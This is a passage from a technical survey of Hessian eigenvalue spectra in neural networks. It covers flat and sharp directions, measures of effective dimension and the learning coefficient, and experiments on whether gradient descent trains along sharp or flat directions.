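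The same method works for regression, where there are no classes. Arjevani studied a three-layer ReLU network that learns the sum of the positive parts of its d inputs, with d units in each hidden layer. For d = 20 the network has 861 weights, and 440 eigenvalues are exactly zero at the minima analysed. The rescaling symmetries account for only 40 of them. The second-layer weights are positive at these minima, so the second set of ReLUs never switches off and behaves like a linear layer. The second and third layers use 441 weights to compute a function with 21 free parameters, which leaves 420 flat directions. Rescaling the first hidden layer adds the other 20.

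Arjevani's formula for the curvature also gives the values of many nonzero eigenvalues. If squared error is defined without the factor ½, 171 of them equal ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, and 170 equal ½ + 1/π, about 0.82. The largest eigenvalue is above 11. Much of what would look like a single bulk in a density plot therefore consists of separate clusters, only one of which is at zero.

Arjevani also proves that a bulk of near-zero eigenvalues exists before training. At random initial weights, the average Hessian of a network with hidden layers of h units has an eigenvalue that occurs at least (h − 1)² times. This eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/h or faster. As the layers get wider, almost all the Hessian eigenvalues of a single random network move close to zero.

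Some measured flatness in ReLU networks may be an artefact of how researchers compute the Hessian. Consider the output ReLU(x − w), with x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its average over x has a second derivative in w of about 0.40 at w = 0. For any single x, however, the output consists of two straight pieces, so automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of zero, and averaging over more examples still gives zero. The missing curvature belongs to the Hessian's residual term, so it matters less as the fit improves.

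The full analysis covers small networks and synthetic data. Arjevani extends it to a simplified AlexNet, an image classifier, with one channel per convolutional layer and no biases or normalization. At certain minima, all but n + 8 of its eigenvalues are zero, where n is the number of pixels, regardless of how many weights the later layers have. For a network trained on MNIST, the symmetry is approximate and the equal eigenvalues become narrow bands. The bands are narrow only if we measure distances in weight space in a way that fits the symmetry, and with ordinary distances they spread into looser clusters. The choice of distance affects the small nonzero eigenvalues, but the exact zeros stay zero.

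### Where the explanations agree and differ

The explanations are mostly compatible, because several causes can operate in the same network. For each explanation, the table shows what should happen when the data change, and what should happen to the outputs on new inputs when the weights move a short way along a flat direction.

| Cause of flatness | With far more examples than weights | With whitened inputs | Outputs on new inputs |
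|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Disappears | Remains | Can change freely |
| Low-variance inputs | Remains | Mostly disappears | Change if the input is unusual in those directions |
| Exact symmetries | Remains | Remains | Do not change |
| Weakly broken symmetries | Remains | Remains | Change slightly |

Evidence from infinite data and from whitened inputs suggests that symmetry causes most of the flatness in small fully connected networks. In large image classifiers trained on relatively few images, the shortage of examples is enough to make most eigenvalues of G zero, regardless of symmetry. Nobody has separated these causes in a network of that size.

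The accounts differ on how many directions are sharp. Class means and cross-class deviations give at most 90 directions for ten classes, regardless of the input. Kühn and Rosenow multiply the number of input directions with substantial variance by nine, which gives 900 on CIFAR-10 and would give more for richer inputs. Both counts can be right if the class directions are the sharpest of the 900, but then protecting only 90 directions while editing a network would leave most of the sharp directions unprotected.

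Kühn and Rosenow also disagree with Arjevani about the structure of the bulk. If weakly broken symmetries explain the bulk, most of the eigenvalues in a ReLU network should be small but nonzero, with exact zeros only where a symmetry survives. Arjevani's regression example has far more exact zeros than the rescaling symmetries allow. However, half of its ReLUs act as linear units, and the two accounts agree once this is taken into account. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth version of it, removes the extra zeros when the second-layer weights are positive. Only Arjevani's account predicts groups of nearly equal eigenvalues, but the density plots used for large networks are too coarse to show them.

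The most useful flat directions for changing a network may be those that are not exact symmetries. Moving along an exact symmetry changes the weights but not the function, whereas Huang and colleagues have reached networks that are not reparameterizations of the original.

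## How many directions count as flat

If most eigenvalues in the bulk are small but not exactly zero, as Kühn and Rosenow expect for ReLU networks, the dimension of the flat subspace depends on how small an eigenvalue must be for its direction to count as flat. Researchers have used several measures of this dimension, which can give very different values for the same network.

### Three ways of counting

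The threshold count is the number of eigenvalues below a cutoff, which can be a fixed value or a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. The other two common measures estimate the number of sharp directions, and the remaining directions count as flat.

The participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It does not change if every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same number.

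The effective dimension is Σ λ/(λ + α), for a chosen positive α. An eigenvalue far above α contributes almost 1, an eigenvalue equal to α contributes ½, and one far below α contributes almost nothing.

Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They add up to 11.111 and their squares add up to 101.01, so the participation ratio is 1.22. With α = 0.1 the effective dimension is 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.5 + 0.091 + 0.010 = 2.50, and with α = 0.01 it is 3.49. Counting the eigenvalues above a cutoff gives three sharp directions at 0.05 and four at 0.005.

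The differences can be far larger in a big network. The earlier example had ten outliers of 10 and ten million eigenvalues of 0.00001. Any cutoff between these values gives ten sharp directions, and the participation ratio is 40. The effective dimension is about 1,010 for α = 0.1 and about 10,000 for α = 0.01.

### Effective dimension and the number of determined weights

David MacKay applied effective dimension to neural networks in 1992, as part of a Bayesian account of training. Before seeing any data, we assume each weight has variance 1/α. If the data give the loss a curvature of λ along an eigenvector, the variance in that direction falls to 1/(λ + α). The fraction removed is λ/(λ + α). Summing this fraction over all eigenvectors gives the effective dimension, which counts the directions the data have determined. The loss in this calculation is a sum over examples, not an average, so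 the eigenvalues grow with the amount of data.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, tested whether the undetermined directions affect the function the network computes. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from a two-dimensional spiral and computed all the eigenvectors of its Hessian. They then moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, in a random direction within the span of the 500 flattest eigenvectors. The classifier gave every point the same label as before. A step of 0.1 within the span of the three sharpest eigenvectors visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

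This is a large difference for a step a hundred times shorter, but the 500 flattest directions are the easiest case. The label test left out almost 1,700 directions between the two groups. In a separate test, the loss looked constant on a random plane within the 2,000 flattest directions, but a network's outputs can change even when its loss doesn't.

Maddox and colleagues also used effective dimension to explain double descent, in which the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get wider. They trained ResNet18 image classifiers of different widths on CIFAR-100. Among those with a training loss below 0.1, the correlation between effective dimension and test loss was 0.94, and wider networks could have a lower effective dimension despite having more weights. The logarithm of the path-norm, a measure computed from the weights alone, correlated equally well with test loss and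 better with test error (0.98 against 0.92). Maddox and colleagues preferred effective dimension because it offers an explanation, and they found the path-norm sensitive to the sizes of the networks being compared.

The ResNet estimates use only the 100 largest eigenvalues, on the grounds that the rest contribute little, so they cannot exceed 100. In the example with ten million tiny eigenvalues, this method would give about 10 when the true value is 10,000. The correlations therefore support the estimate as a measure of the largest eigenvalues, but they don't establish how many directions the data determine.

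### Spectra without a gap

These disagreements matter mainly when no wide gap separates the sharp eigenvalues from the flat ones. Granziol found no such gap in a VGG-16, and several later measurements suggest that networks commonly lack one.

*Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure* (Tang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the eigenvalues of well-trained convolutional networks and language models follow a power law, in which the kth largest eigenvalue is proportional to 1/kˢ for some exponent s. If s is 1, the eleventh eigenvalue is only 9 percent smaller than the tenth, and lowering the cutoff between sharp and flat tenfold gives ten times as many sharp directions. The paper also reports that standard sharpness measures, which often predict generalization in convolutional networks, were nearly useless for predicting it in language models, but that the power-law structure did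 predict it during training.

*On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) fitted a power law to relatively large eigenvalues, so the fit doesn't describe those closest to zero. Its statistical test rejected a power law for random networks but not for well-trained ones, and failing to reject a law is weaker than confirming it. A smooth power law is also hard to reconcile with the break that Papyan found after about ten eigenvalues in ten-class classifiers.

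Huang and colleagues computed the complete Hessian spectrum of five recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. Each network had 64 hidden units and 4,611 weights, and learned to remember the last nonzero signal on each of three input channels. The participation ratio averaged 23.2, which suggests that about half a percent of the directions are sharp. But the remaining eigenvalues decayed smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, and the number of flat directions depended heavily on the cutoff. The median largest eigenvalue was 10.8. The last column gives the rise in loss that the quadratic expansion predicts for a step of length 1 along a direction whose eigenvalue equals the cutoff.

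| Cutoff, as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions (median) | Share of weights | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% | 0.00000054 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 | 62.8% | 0.0000054 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% | 0.000054 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 | 89.9% | 0.00054 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% | 0.0054 |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% | 0.054 |

No range of cutoffs gives nearly the same count, so the eigenvalues show no gap between sharp and flat directions. Even the loosest cutoff leaves 46 sharp directions, twice the participation ratio, and the strictest leaves 2,910. The choice of cutoff matters in practice because it also determines which directions Huang and colleagues' method can follow from one network to another.

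They also derived a cutoff from the largest increase in loss they were willing to accept. A direction counts as flat if a step of 1 percent of the weight vector's length raises the function-matching loss by at most 0.05. The quadratic expansion then gives an eigenvalue cutoff of 0.1 divided by the squared step length. For a weight vector of length 100, the step length is 1 and the cutoff is 0.1.

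With this rule, they compared convolutional networks of several widths, trained on different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. The share of weight-space directions that counted as flat grew with width and shrank as classes were added, and these trends held for other tolerances. A rule based on output change makes such comparisons easier to interpret than a bare eigenvalue cutoff does, but it still requires choosing a percentage and a tolerance.

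### Rescaling the weights changes the count

The count can also change when the function doesn't. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, applied the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units to whole layers. In a network with first-layer weights θ₁ and second-layer weights θ₂, the symmetry means that for any positive number c

L(θ₁, θ₂) = L(cθ₁, θ₂/c).

Differentiating both sides twice and solving for the Hessian at the rescaled weights gives

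Hessian(cθ₁, θ₂/c) = D · Hessian(θ₁, θ₂) · D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/c for each first-layer weight and c for each second-layer weight. The curvature among first-layer weights falls by a factor of c², the curvature among second-layer weights rises by c², and the mixed entries stay the same.

Dinh and colleagues concluded that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent one that is as sharp as we like. They extended the argument to many directions at once in deeper networks. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen value. Rescaling can therefore move many small nonzero eigenvalues above a fixed cutoff.

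A network with two inputs, one linear hidden unit and two outputs illustrates the effect on each measure. Its incoming weights are (1, 0), its outgoing weights are (1, 0), and it fits its targets exactly under squared error. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Now multiply the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing ones by 10:

| Measure | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|
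| Eigenvalues | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 100.01, 100, 0.01, 0 |
| Flat directions, cutoff at 10⁻³ of the largest | 1 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Effective dimension, α = 0.1 | 2.77 | 2.09 |
| Eigenvalues of exactly zero | 1 | 1 |

Only the number of exact zeros survives. This holds in general, because D is invertible and multiplying by it cannot change a matrix's rank.

Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling changes effective dimension, so they compare only networks with the same parameterization. This excludes changes of variables but not the rescaling in the table, which stays within one architecture. A better defence is that training may not produce such lopsided weights. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) agrees that equivalent weights can be arbitrarily sharp, but argues that deep linear networks tend towards the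 flat ones.

Others have looked for measures that rescaling can't change. Multiplying one layer's weights by c divides every eigenvalue of that layer's block of the Hessian by c², so the proportions between them stay the same. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses such a measure, the Rényi entropy of the Hessian, which depends on how evenly the curvature is spread. Nonlinear changes of variables still alter the entropy, as the paper notes. In a ReLU network, one can also rescale each hidden unit separately, which changes the proportions within a layer.

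Measuring steps as fractions of the weights also works when units are rescaled separately. The curvatures become wᵢhᵢⱼwⱼ, where hᵢⱼ is an entry of the Hessian, and the factors of c cancel. The saliency that Le Cun and colleagues used for pruning is half a diagonal entry of this matrix, so rescaling doesn't change it either. The drawback is that a weight of zero always looks flat, however strongly the output depends on it.

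Maddox and colleagues also measured how large a random perturbation of the weights can be before the training error rises by 0.1. When the perturbations had the same scale for every weight, the resulting sharpness had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss across the ResNets, the opposite sign from what the theory predicts. When the perturbations grew with the size of each weight, the correlation was 0.71. Effective dimension correlated better with test loss, even though it has no protection against rescaling.

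A flatness cutoff therefore means little without a stated parameterization and unit of distance. Rescaling also changes the length of the weight vector, so even Huang and colleagues' output-based rule can give different counts of flat directions for equivalent networks.

### Where counting zeros misleads

Exact zero eigenvalues survive rescaling, but counting them can still overstate the number of flat directions, because a zero eigenvalue describes only the second-order behaviour of the loss. Consider the loss x² + y⁴, whose Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the loss has to stay below a tolerance ε, x can reach about ε^(1/2) and y about ε^(1/4), so the area of the allowed region is proportional to ε^(3/4). If the y direction were flat, as the Hessian's rank of one suggests, the area would be proportional to ε^(1/2). Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 16 therefore shrinks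 the area by a factor of 8, rather than the factor of 4 expected if y were flat.

The loss of the two-weight network also rises as the fourth power of the distance along its flat direction, but only because the curve ab = 1 bends. Its low-loss region is a strip along the curve, with a width proportional to ε^(1/2). With ab − 1 as a coordinate, the loss is exactly half the square of that coordinate. Measuring the loss along a straight line therefore can't distinguish a restricted direction from a curved valley.

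Sumio Watanabe's learning coefficient measures the restriction directly. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define a version for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^Λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where Λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant and m is a positive integer, usually less important than Λ. For an ordinary quadratic minimum in P dimensions, Λ is P/2. For x² + y⁴ it is ¾, so twice the coefficient, which serves as an effective number of constrained directions, is 1.5. In the terms of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument, halving the tolerance requires Λ more bits to specify the weights.

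Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves Λ unchanged, so the rescalings of Dinh and colleagues do not affect it. Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, where Λ replaces half the number of parameters in the complexity penalty. The theory calls a model "singular" if the data cannot fully determine its weights, as is the case for neural networks.

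Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, connect the measures. At any local minimum of the expected loss, provided the loss is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series near each point),

effective dimension ≤ rank of the Hessian ≤ 2Λ.

The first inequality holds because each nonzero eigenvalue contributes less than 1 to the effective dimension. The second follows from changing coordinates so that the loss becomes a sum of r squares, where r is the Hessian's rank, plus a remainder in the other coordinates. The remainder is never negative, so it can only shrink the low-loss region. Counting zero eigenvalues therefore either gives the right amount of freedom or overstates it.

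One of their examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs (26 weights). They compare three minima that compute the same function, where 2Λ is 14, 21 and 14 and the Hessian rank is 14, 21 and 12. Going by rank, the third minimum has two more flat directions than the first, but its low-loss region shrinks at the same rate as the loss threshold is lowered. The example also shows that Λ depends on the location in weight space, not just on the function the network computes.

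*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives an upper bound on Λ for networks with polynomial activations. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of directions due to the architecture's symmetries. If every hidden unit contributes to the function and the outputs change to first order along only r < d directions, Λ is at most (d + r)/4. Together the two bounds imply that each zero eigenvalue beyond those from symmetry counts for between zero and half as much as a curved direction. The loss x² + y⁴, with d = 2 and r = 1, reaches the upper bound.

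### Estimating the learning coefficient in networks

Exact values of Λ exist for few architectures, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights near the trained weights w*. The sampler favours low loss and adds a penalty of (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², which keeps it nearby. In practice it takes small-batch gradient steps with added random noise. With n examples and β = 1/log n, the estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

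For a purely quadratic loss, the samples have variance 1/(nβλ + γ) along a direction with curvature λ, so that direction adds ½ · λ/(λ + α) to the estimate, where α = γ/(nβ). The estimate is then exactly half the effective dimension. The γ term reintroduces a cutoff and some sensitivity to rescaling, though Λ itself has neither. In Muta and Imaizumi's experiments, with 1,024 inputs and γ = 1, α is about 0.007.

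The choice of γ therefore needs care. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the estimates to track how small transformers develop, sets γ so that the samples cover the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived the theoretical values, and found that its estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. They then trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of about zero. There are no theoretical values to check the ResNet estimates against, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

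Smaller networks allow a comparison with the Hessian itself. Muta and Imaizumi built networks with GELU units whose output is always zero, and found that twice the estimate was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues decayed so gradually that the exact rank was hard to determine. The results did not clearly support the bound for ReLU units, whose corner violates the theorem's smoothness condition.

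Theory also provides more values to check against. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for shallow networks with quadratic activations. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound for smooth activations that matches known values when the network has a single input.

Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since the sampler may need many passes through the data to settle. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the local volume itself from a small number of samples. It can define the region by the change in the network's predictions, so the trained weights don't have to be at a minimum of the training loss.

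## Whether training moves in sharp or flat directions

A network can have many flat directions without training using them. If the loss fell only along the few sharp directions, a network confined to the flat ones could not learn. Researchers who restricted training to one kind of direction at a time found that it happens in the flat directions. Earlier researchers had concluded from measurements of the gradient that it happens in the sharp ones.

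### The gradient's share in the sharpest directions

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, split the gradient g into two parts. One part, g_top, lies in the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is the number of classes. Its share of the gradient is

share = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖².

They trained three image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch form of gradient descent, and computed g and the Hessian on the whole training set. The smallest classifier had two hidden layers of 100 units and almost 90,000 weights, and the largest was a ResNet-18. In all three, the share started small and quickly rose to nearly 1. For a random direction in the smallest network, the share would be about 0.0001.

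To cover more cases, they measured the cosine between g and the Hessian times g, which takes far less computation than finding eigenvectors. The cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99 in nine settings, including training on random labels and a regression task. This is weaker evidence, because the cosine is 1 for a gradient along any single eigenvector with positive curvature, whether sharp or flat.

The sharp subspace also persisted. After about 100 training steps, the top ten Hessian eigenvectors of a ten-class network spanned much the same subspace as they did far later, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors was not stable in this way.

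A small step of size η along the negative gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a step along g_top alone should lower it almost as much. From this, Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning might happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace, without using the flat directions. They supported this with a two-class model in which every direction outside the top two is exactly flat, so the gradient stays within those two. They did not train a network with steps projected onto the sharp subspace, and warned that doing so might change the spectrum or destabilise that subspace.

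### Training with only part of each step

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran that experiment. They trained with SGD until g_top had at least 95 percent of the gradient's length on a running average, which is a share of 0.90 in the earlier measure. They then switched to one of two rules:

- sharp-only: w ← w − ηPĝ
- flat-only: w ← w − η(I − P)ĝ

Here ĝ is the batch gradient and P is the projection onto the top k eigenvectors, recomputed at every step. "Flat-only" is a loose name because the rule removes only those k directions.

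The experiments used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences. When steps were restricted to the sharp directions, the loss stopped falling, and over longer runs it slowly rose. When steps were restricted to the flat directions, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, even though this restriction discards most of each step. The switch from ordinary SGD to restricted steps came when the convolutional network had a training accuracy of only 53 percent and the transformer 69 percent, so the result is not limited to the end of training. Training only in the sharp directions also failed with cross-entropy loss and with two standard image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet8.

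### A valley with one steep direction and one gentle one

Song and colleagues explain the result with the loss L = ½(1000x² + y²), a valley with steep walls along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. Each SGD step uses one of two batch losses, chosen at random: L + 100xy or L − 100xy, which average to L. The step size is 0.0001. The table shows one step from the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, which is slightly up one wall.

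| | Sharp direction, x | Flat direction, y |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 1,000 | 1 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| Full gradient | 10 | 0.5 |
| Average move | −0.001 | −0.00005 |
| Random part of the move | ±0.005 | ±0.0001 |
| Average change in loss | +0.003 | −0.000025 |

The gradient lies almost entirely along x, with a share of 0.998. But the random part of the move along x is five times the average part, so the step is equally likely to end at x = 0.004, nearer the floor, or at x = 0.014, farther from it. The outward move adds more to the loss than the inward move removes, so the loss along x rises on average. The gradient pulls x back toward the floor and the noise pushes it away, which keeps x at a typical distance of about 0.023y. At that distance the gradient is still about 23 times larger along x than along y. The loss falls over time because y halves about every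 6,900 steps. If steps are restricted to the sharp direction, y never changes and the loss hovers around 0.19.

The earlier inference fails because it leaves out the second-order term of the loss, which includes the noise. For quadratic losses, *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step size below which each kind of projected step lowers the expected loss. At the point in the table, this limit is about 0.000077 for a step along x and 0.4 for a step along y.

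Without noise, x shrinks by 10 percent per step, and after 100 steps almost all of the gradient lies along y. Song and colleagues found the same in the MNIST network. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the fraction of the gradient in the sharp subspace fell to nearly zero, while the loss and the largest eigenvalues changed smoothly. When they switched back, the fraction returned to nearly 1. The two methods' paths stayed close together, so the gradient's direction was a poor guide to where the weights were heading.

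Gur-Ari and colleagues had considered this possibility. To first order, a full-batch step multiplies the gradient by I − η(Hessian), which shrinks the gradient's sharp components fastest and should leave it in the bulk. They rejected the argument partly because the loss in their two-class model has no slope along its flat directions, though in real networks it evidently has some.

The quadratic model matches the networks less well for flat-only training. In the model, flat-only training freezes x at 0.01, so the loss can never fall below 0.05, whereas the networks showed no such limit in the reported runs.

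### Large steps that bounce between the walls

The gradient can be misleading even without noise. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described how the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to about 2/η and then hovers there when full-batch gradient descent takes large steps. They called this regime the edge of stability, because gradient descent with learning rate η diverges above 2/η. At 2/η, each step moves the weights across the valley to a point with about the same loss, and the next step moves them back. The gradient is large and points in a sharp direction on both sides, but successive steps cancel.

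Song and colleagues trained the MNIST network this way with a step size η of 0.1, so 2/η was 20. When the largest Hessian eigenvalue reached 20, the share of the gradient in the sharp subspace jumped to nearly 1. Progress again stopped when they used only the sharp part of each step, but not when they used only the flat part.

Momentum suits this geometry because it adds a decaying sum of past steps to each new one. Steps that alternate in sign cancel, while steps that keep the same direction grow to ten times their original size if the decay factor is 0.9. In the MNIST network with a nominal step size of 0.01, momentum gave an effective step size of 0.1005 outside the sharp subspace and 0.0012 inside it. Across the networks, training was faster when the effective step size outside the sharp subspace was larger.

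The sharp part of each step still affects training. Sharp-only training lowered the largest eigenvalue, and flat-only training raised it faster than SGD did. *BSFA* (2025) scaled the two parts separately and found that the sharp part mainly affects stability and the flat part mainly affects speed. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used flat-only steps from the start of training. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the networks often matched or beat SGD's accuracy, but training frequently diverged at larger step sizes.

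The split also appears when several workers train separate copies of a network and periodically average them. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), keeping only the part of the averaged step along sharp directions did not sustain training, while keeping only the rest closely matched standard Local SGD.

### Why the sharp subspace stays in place

The persistence of the sharp subspace needs its own explanation, since the weights keep moving. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that the sharp subspaces at two checkpoints will look alike if the weights have barely moved between them. They therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance the weights moved:

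instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖w′ − w‖,

where the overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. They call a subspace stable only if its overlap is near 1 and its instability is low.

In a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both with ten classes, only the subspace spanned by the top nine directions passed this test. The subspaces spanned by the top 5, 10, 15 and 20 did not, although nearly all had overlaps close to 1. The earlier work also compared checkpoints far apart, so small steps cannot explain all of its evidence.

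To explain the stability, Liao and Kyrillidis identify the nine directions with the class-average gradients g_c minus the overall gradient g, which is close to Papyan's account of the outliers. These ten differences, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. For training in infinitesimal full-batch steps, they prove that

‖dP/dt‖² ≤ (4/σ²) [(C − 1)‖(I − P)(Hessian)g‖² + Σ ‖(I − P)(Hessian_c)g‖²].

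P is now the projection onto these nine directions, C is the number of classes, Hessian_c is the Hessian of the loss on class c alone, and the sum runs over C − 1 classes. σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the differences, so σ is large when the differences are long and point in distinct directions. As the weights follow the gradient, each g_c changes at the rate −(Hessian_c)g. Only the part of this change outside the subspace rotates it, and that part is small when curvature outside the subspace is small. In both stable networks, σ was much larger than the terms inside the brackets.

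A three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation failed the test even though its step-by-step overlap stayed near 1. It had no clear gap between outlier and bulk eigenvalues, and the class differences matched only about 0.6 of its sharp subspace. This fits the finding by Ghorbani and colleagues that batch normalisation suppresses outliers. The theorem assumes the gap exists, and Liao and Kyrillidis do not explain why it forms.

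### Choosing directions by gradient share

If neither the sharpest directions nor all the others together are the natural place for learning, one could select directions by how much of the gradient they contain. AliAhmad and Shukla (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, tried this on networks that learn to solve a differential equation by minimising their violation of it at sample points. For each Hessian eigenvector vᵢ they compute the share

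aᵢ = (gᵀvᵢ)² / ‖g‖².

At every step, they rank the eigenvectors by share and keep the smallest set whose shares add up to a threshold, such as 0.95.

The wave equation experiment used a network with 1,981 weights and full-batch gradient descent, and chose each step length by testing whether the loss falls. Training only along the selected eigenvectors gave a solution error 6 to 21 percent higher than training along all directions. The selected eigenvectors came from both ends of the spectrum, the largest eigenvalues and those near zero. With a fixed step size, the selection collapsed to the single sharpest eigenvector after a spike in the loss, and progress nearly stopped. Choosing eigenvectors by their share of the gradient therefore has the same weakness as the original measurements when the weights bounce between the walls of a valley in the loss.

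A second experiment used Gauss-Newton steps, which divide each gradient component by its curvature and so are longer in flatter directions. On Poisson's equation, runs restricted to a median of 10 to 16 directions had solution errors comparable to the full method's when both tested the step length in the same way. But the restricted runs needed 1,300 to 2,600 steps to reach a training loss that the full method reached in 70 or fewer.

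Batch noise also mattered when AliAhmad and Shukla trained on Burgers' equation, whose solution develops a sharp front, using batches of half the sample points. When they selected directions by the batch gradient, almost all were among the 50 sharpest, and the training loss levelled off three to four orders of magnitude above that of the full method. Selecting by the full gradient added flatter directions, and with the strictest threshold the loss came within a factor of 2 to 60 of the best full run's. The higher training loss did not make the solutions less accurate, because every run's error was concentrated at the front, where the sample points were too sparse to resolve it.

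These are single runs on networks of at most 6,391 weights. Finding the directions requires a full decomposition at every step, which made the restricted runs on Burgers' equation about three times slower per step than the unrestricted ones.

### What kind of flat direction supports learning

The flat-only runs of Song and colleagues removed ten directions from a network of roughly 200,000 weights. The remaining directions included Papyan's cross-class directions and most of those that are sharp by Kühn and Rosenow's count. The runs therefore show that learning doesn't need the ten sharpest directions, but not that it can proceed in the flattest ones.

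Gradient descent does not move along directions with exactly zero curvature in the Gauss-Newton matrix. Under squared error, such a direction d satisfies Jₙd = 0 for every training example, so the slope of the loss along d, which is the average of rₙᵀJₙd, is also zero. In the network for Poisson's equation, the matrix has rank 500, so 1,481 of the 1,981 directions have no slope at any given step. Training moves along directions whose curvature is small but not zero, and it has to move far along them. If the loss is quadratic, reducing it by 0.5 along a direction with curvature 0.0001 takes a distance of 100.

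*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) divides weight space differently, using the derivatives of the trained weights with respect to the initial ones, and also finds directions that are of little use for learning. Along most directions, called the bulk, training leaves a small change to the initial weights almost unaltered. Training restricted to bulk directions failed unless it had about 4,000 of them, whereas about 300 of the directions in which training shrinks such changes were enough. This bulk is not the Hessian's bulk, so the result does not contradict the flat-only runs.

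The zero-slope argument applies only to the data used to compute the curvature. A direction that leaves every output on the old training examples unchanged can still have a slope under a new task's loss, unless it comes from an exact symmetry of the network. The network may therefore be able to learn something new by moving its weights within a subspace that is flat on the old data, even where further training on that data would not move them.

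## Building low-loss lines, planes and volumes

If a smooth surface of equally good solutions passes through a minimum, the curvature along that surface must be zero there. Many near-zero eigenvalues therefore make a large low-loss region plausible, but they do not guarantee low loss far from the trained weights, which has to be measured. From 2018, researchers made such measurements on lines, planes and volumes of weights. Most of them found low loss by training, without using the Hessian.

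### Training in a random subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few dimensions a network needs to learn a task. They start from random weights w₀ and allow only weights of the form

w = w₀ + Vz,

where V is a fixed random matrix with one row per weight and d columns, each of length 1. Training adjusts only the d entries of z, which start at zero. They repeat this with larger and larger d. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network performs at least 90 percent as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

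In three dimensions, a random plane almost always crosses a given line, but a random line almost always misses it. In general, a random subspace of dimension d meets a flat set of solutions of dimension s if d + s is at least P, the number of weights. The smallest d that works is therefore an estimate of P − s, the number of constraints a solution has to satisfy.

In their test problem, 1,000 weights are split into ten groups of 100, and each group must sum to a given number. Solutions satisfy these ten conditions and can vary freely in the other 990 dimensions. Training first succeeded at a subspace dimension of d = 10. Because the loss is quadratic, its Hessian is the same everywhere, with ten nonzero eigenvalues and 990 zeros. In a network, the set of solutions is curved, so the intrinsic dimension need not equal the number of sharp directions at any one minimum.

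| Task and network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| MNIST with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 | 19.8% |

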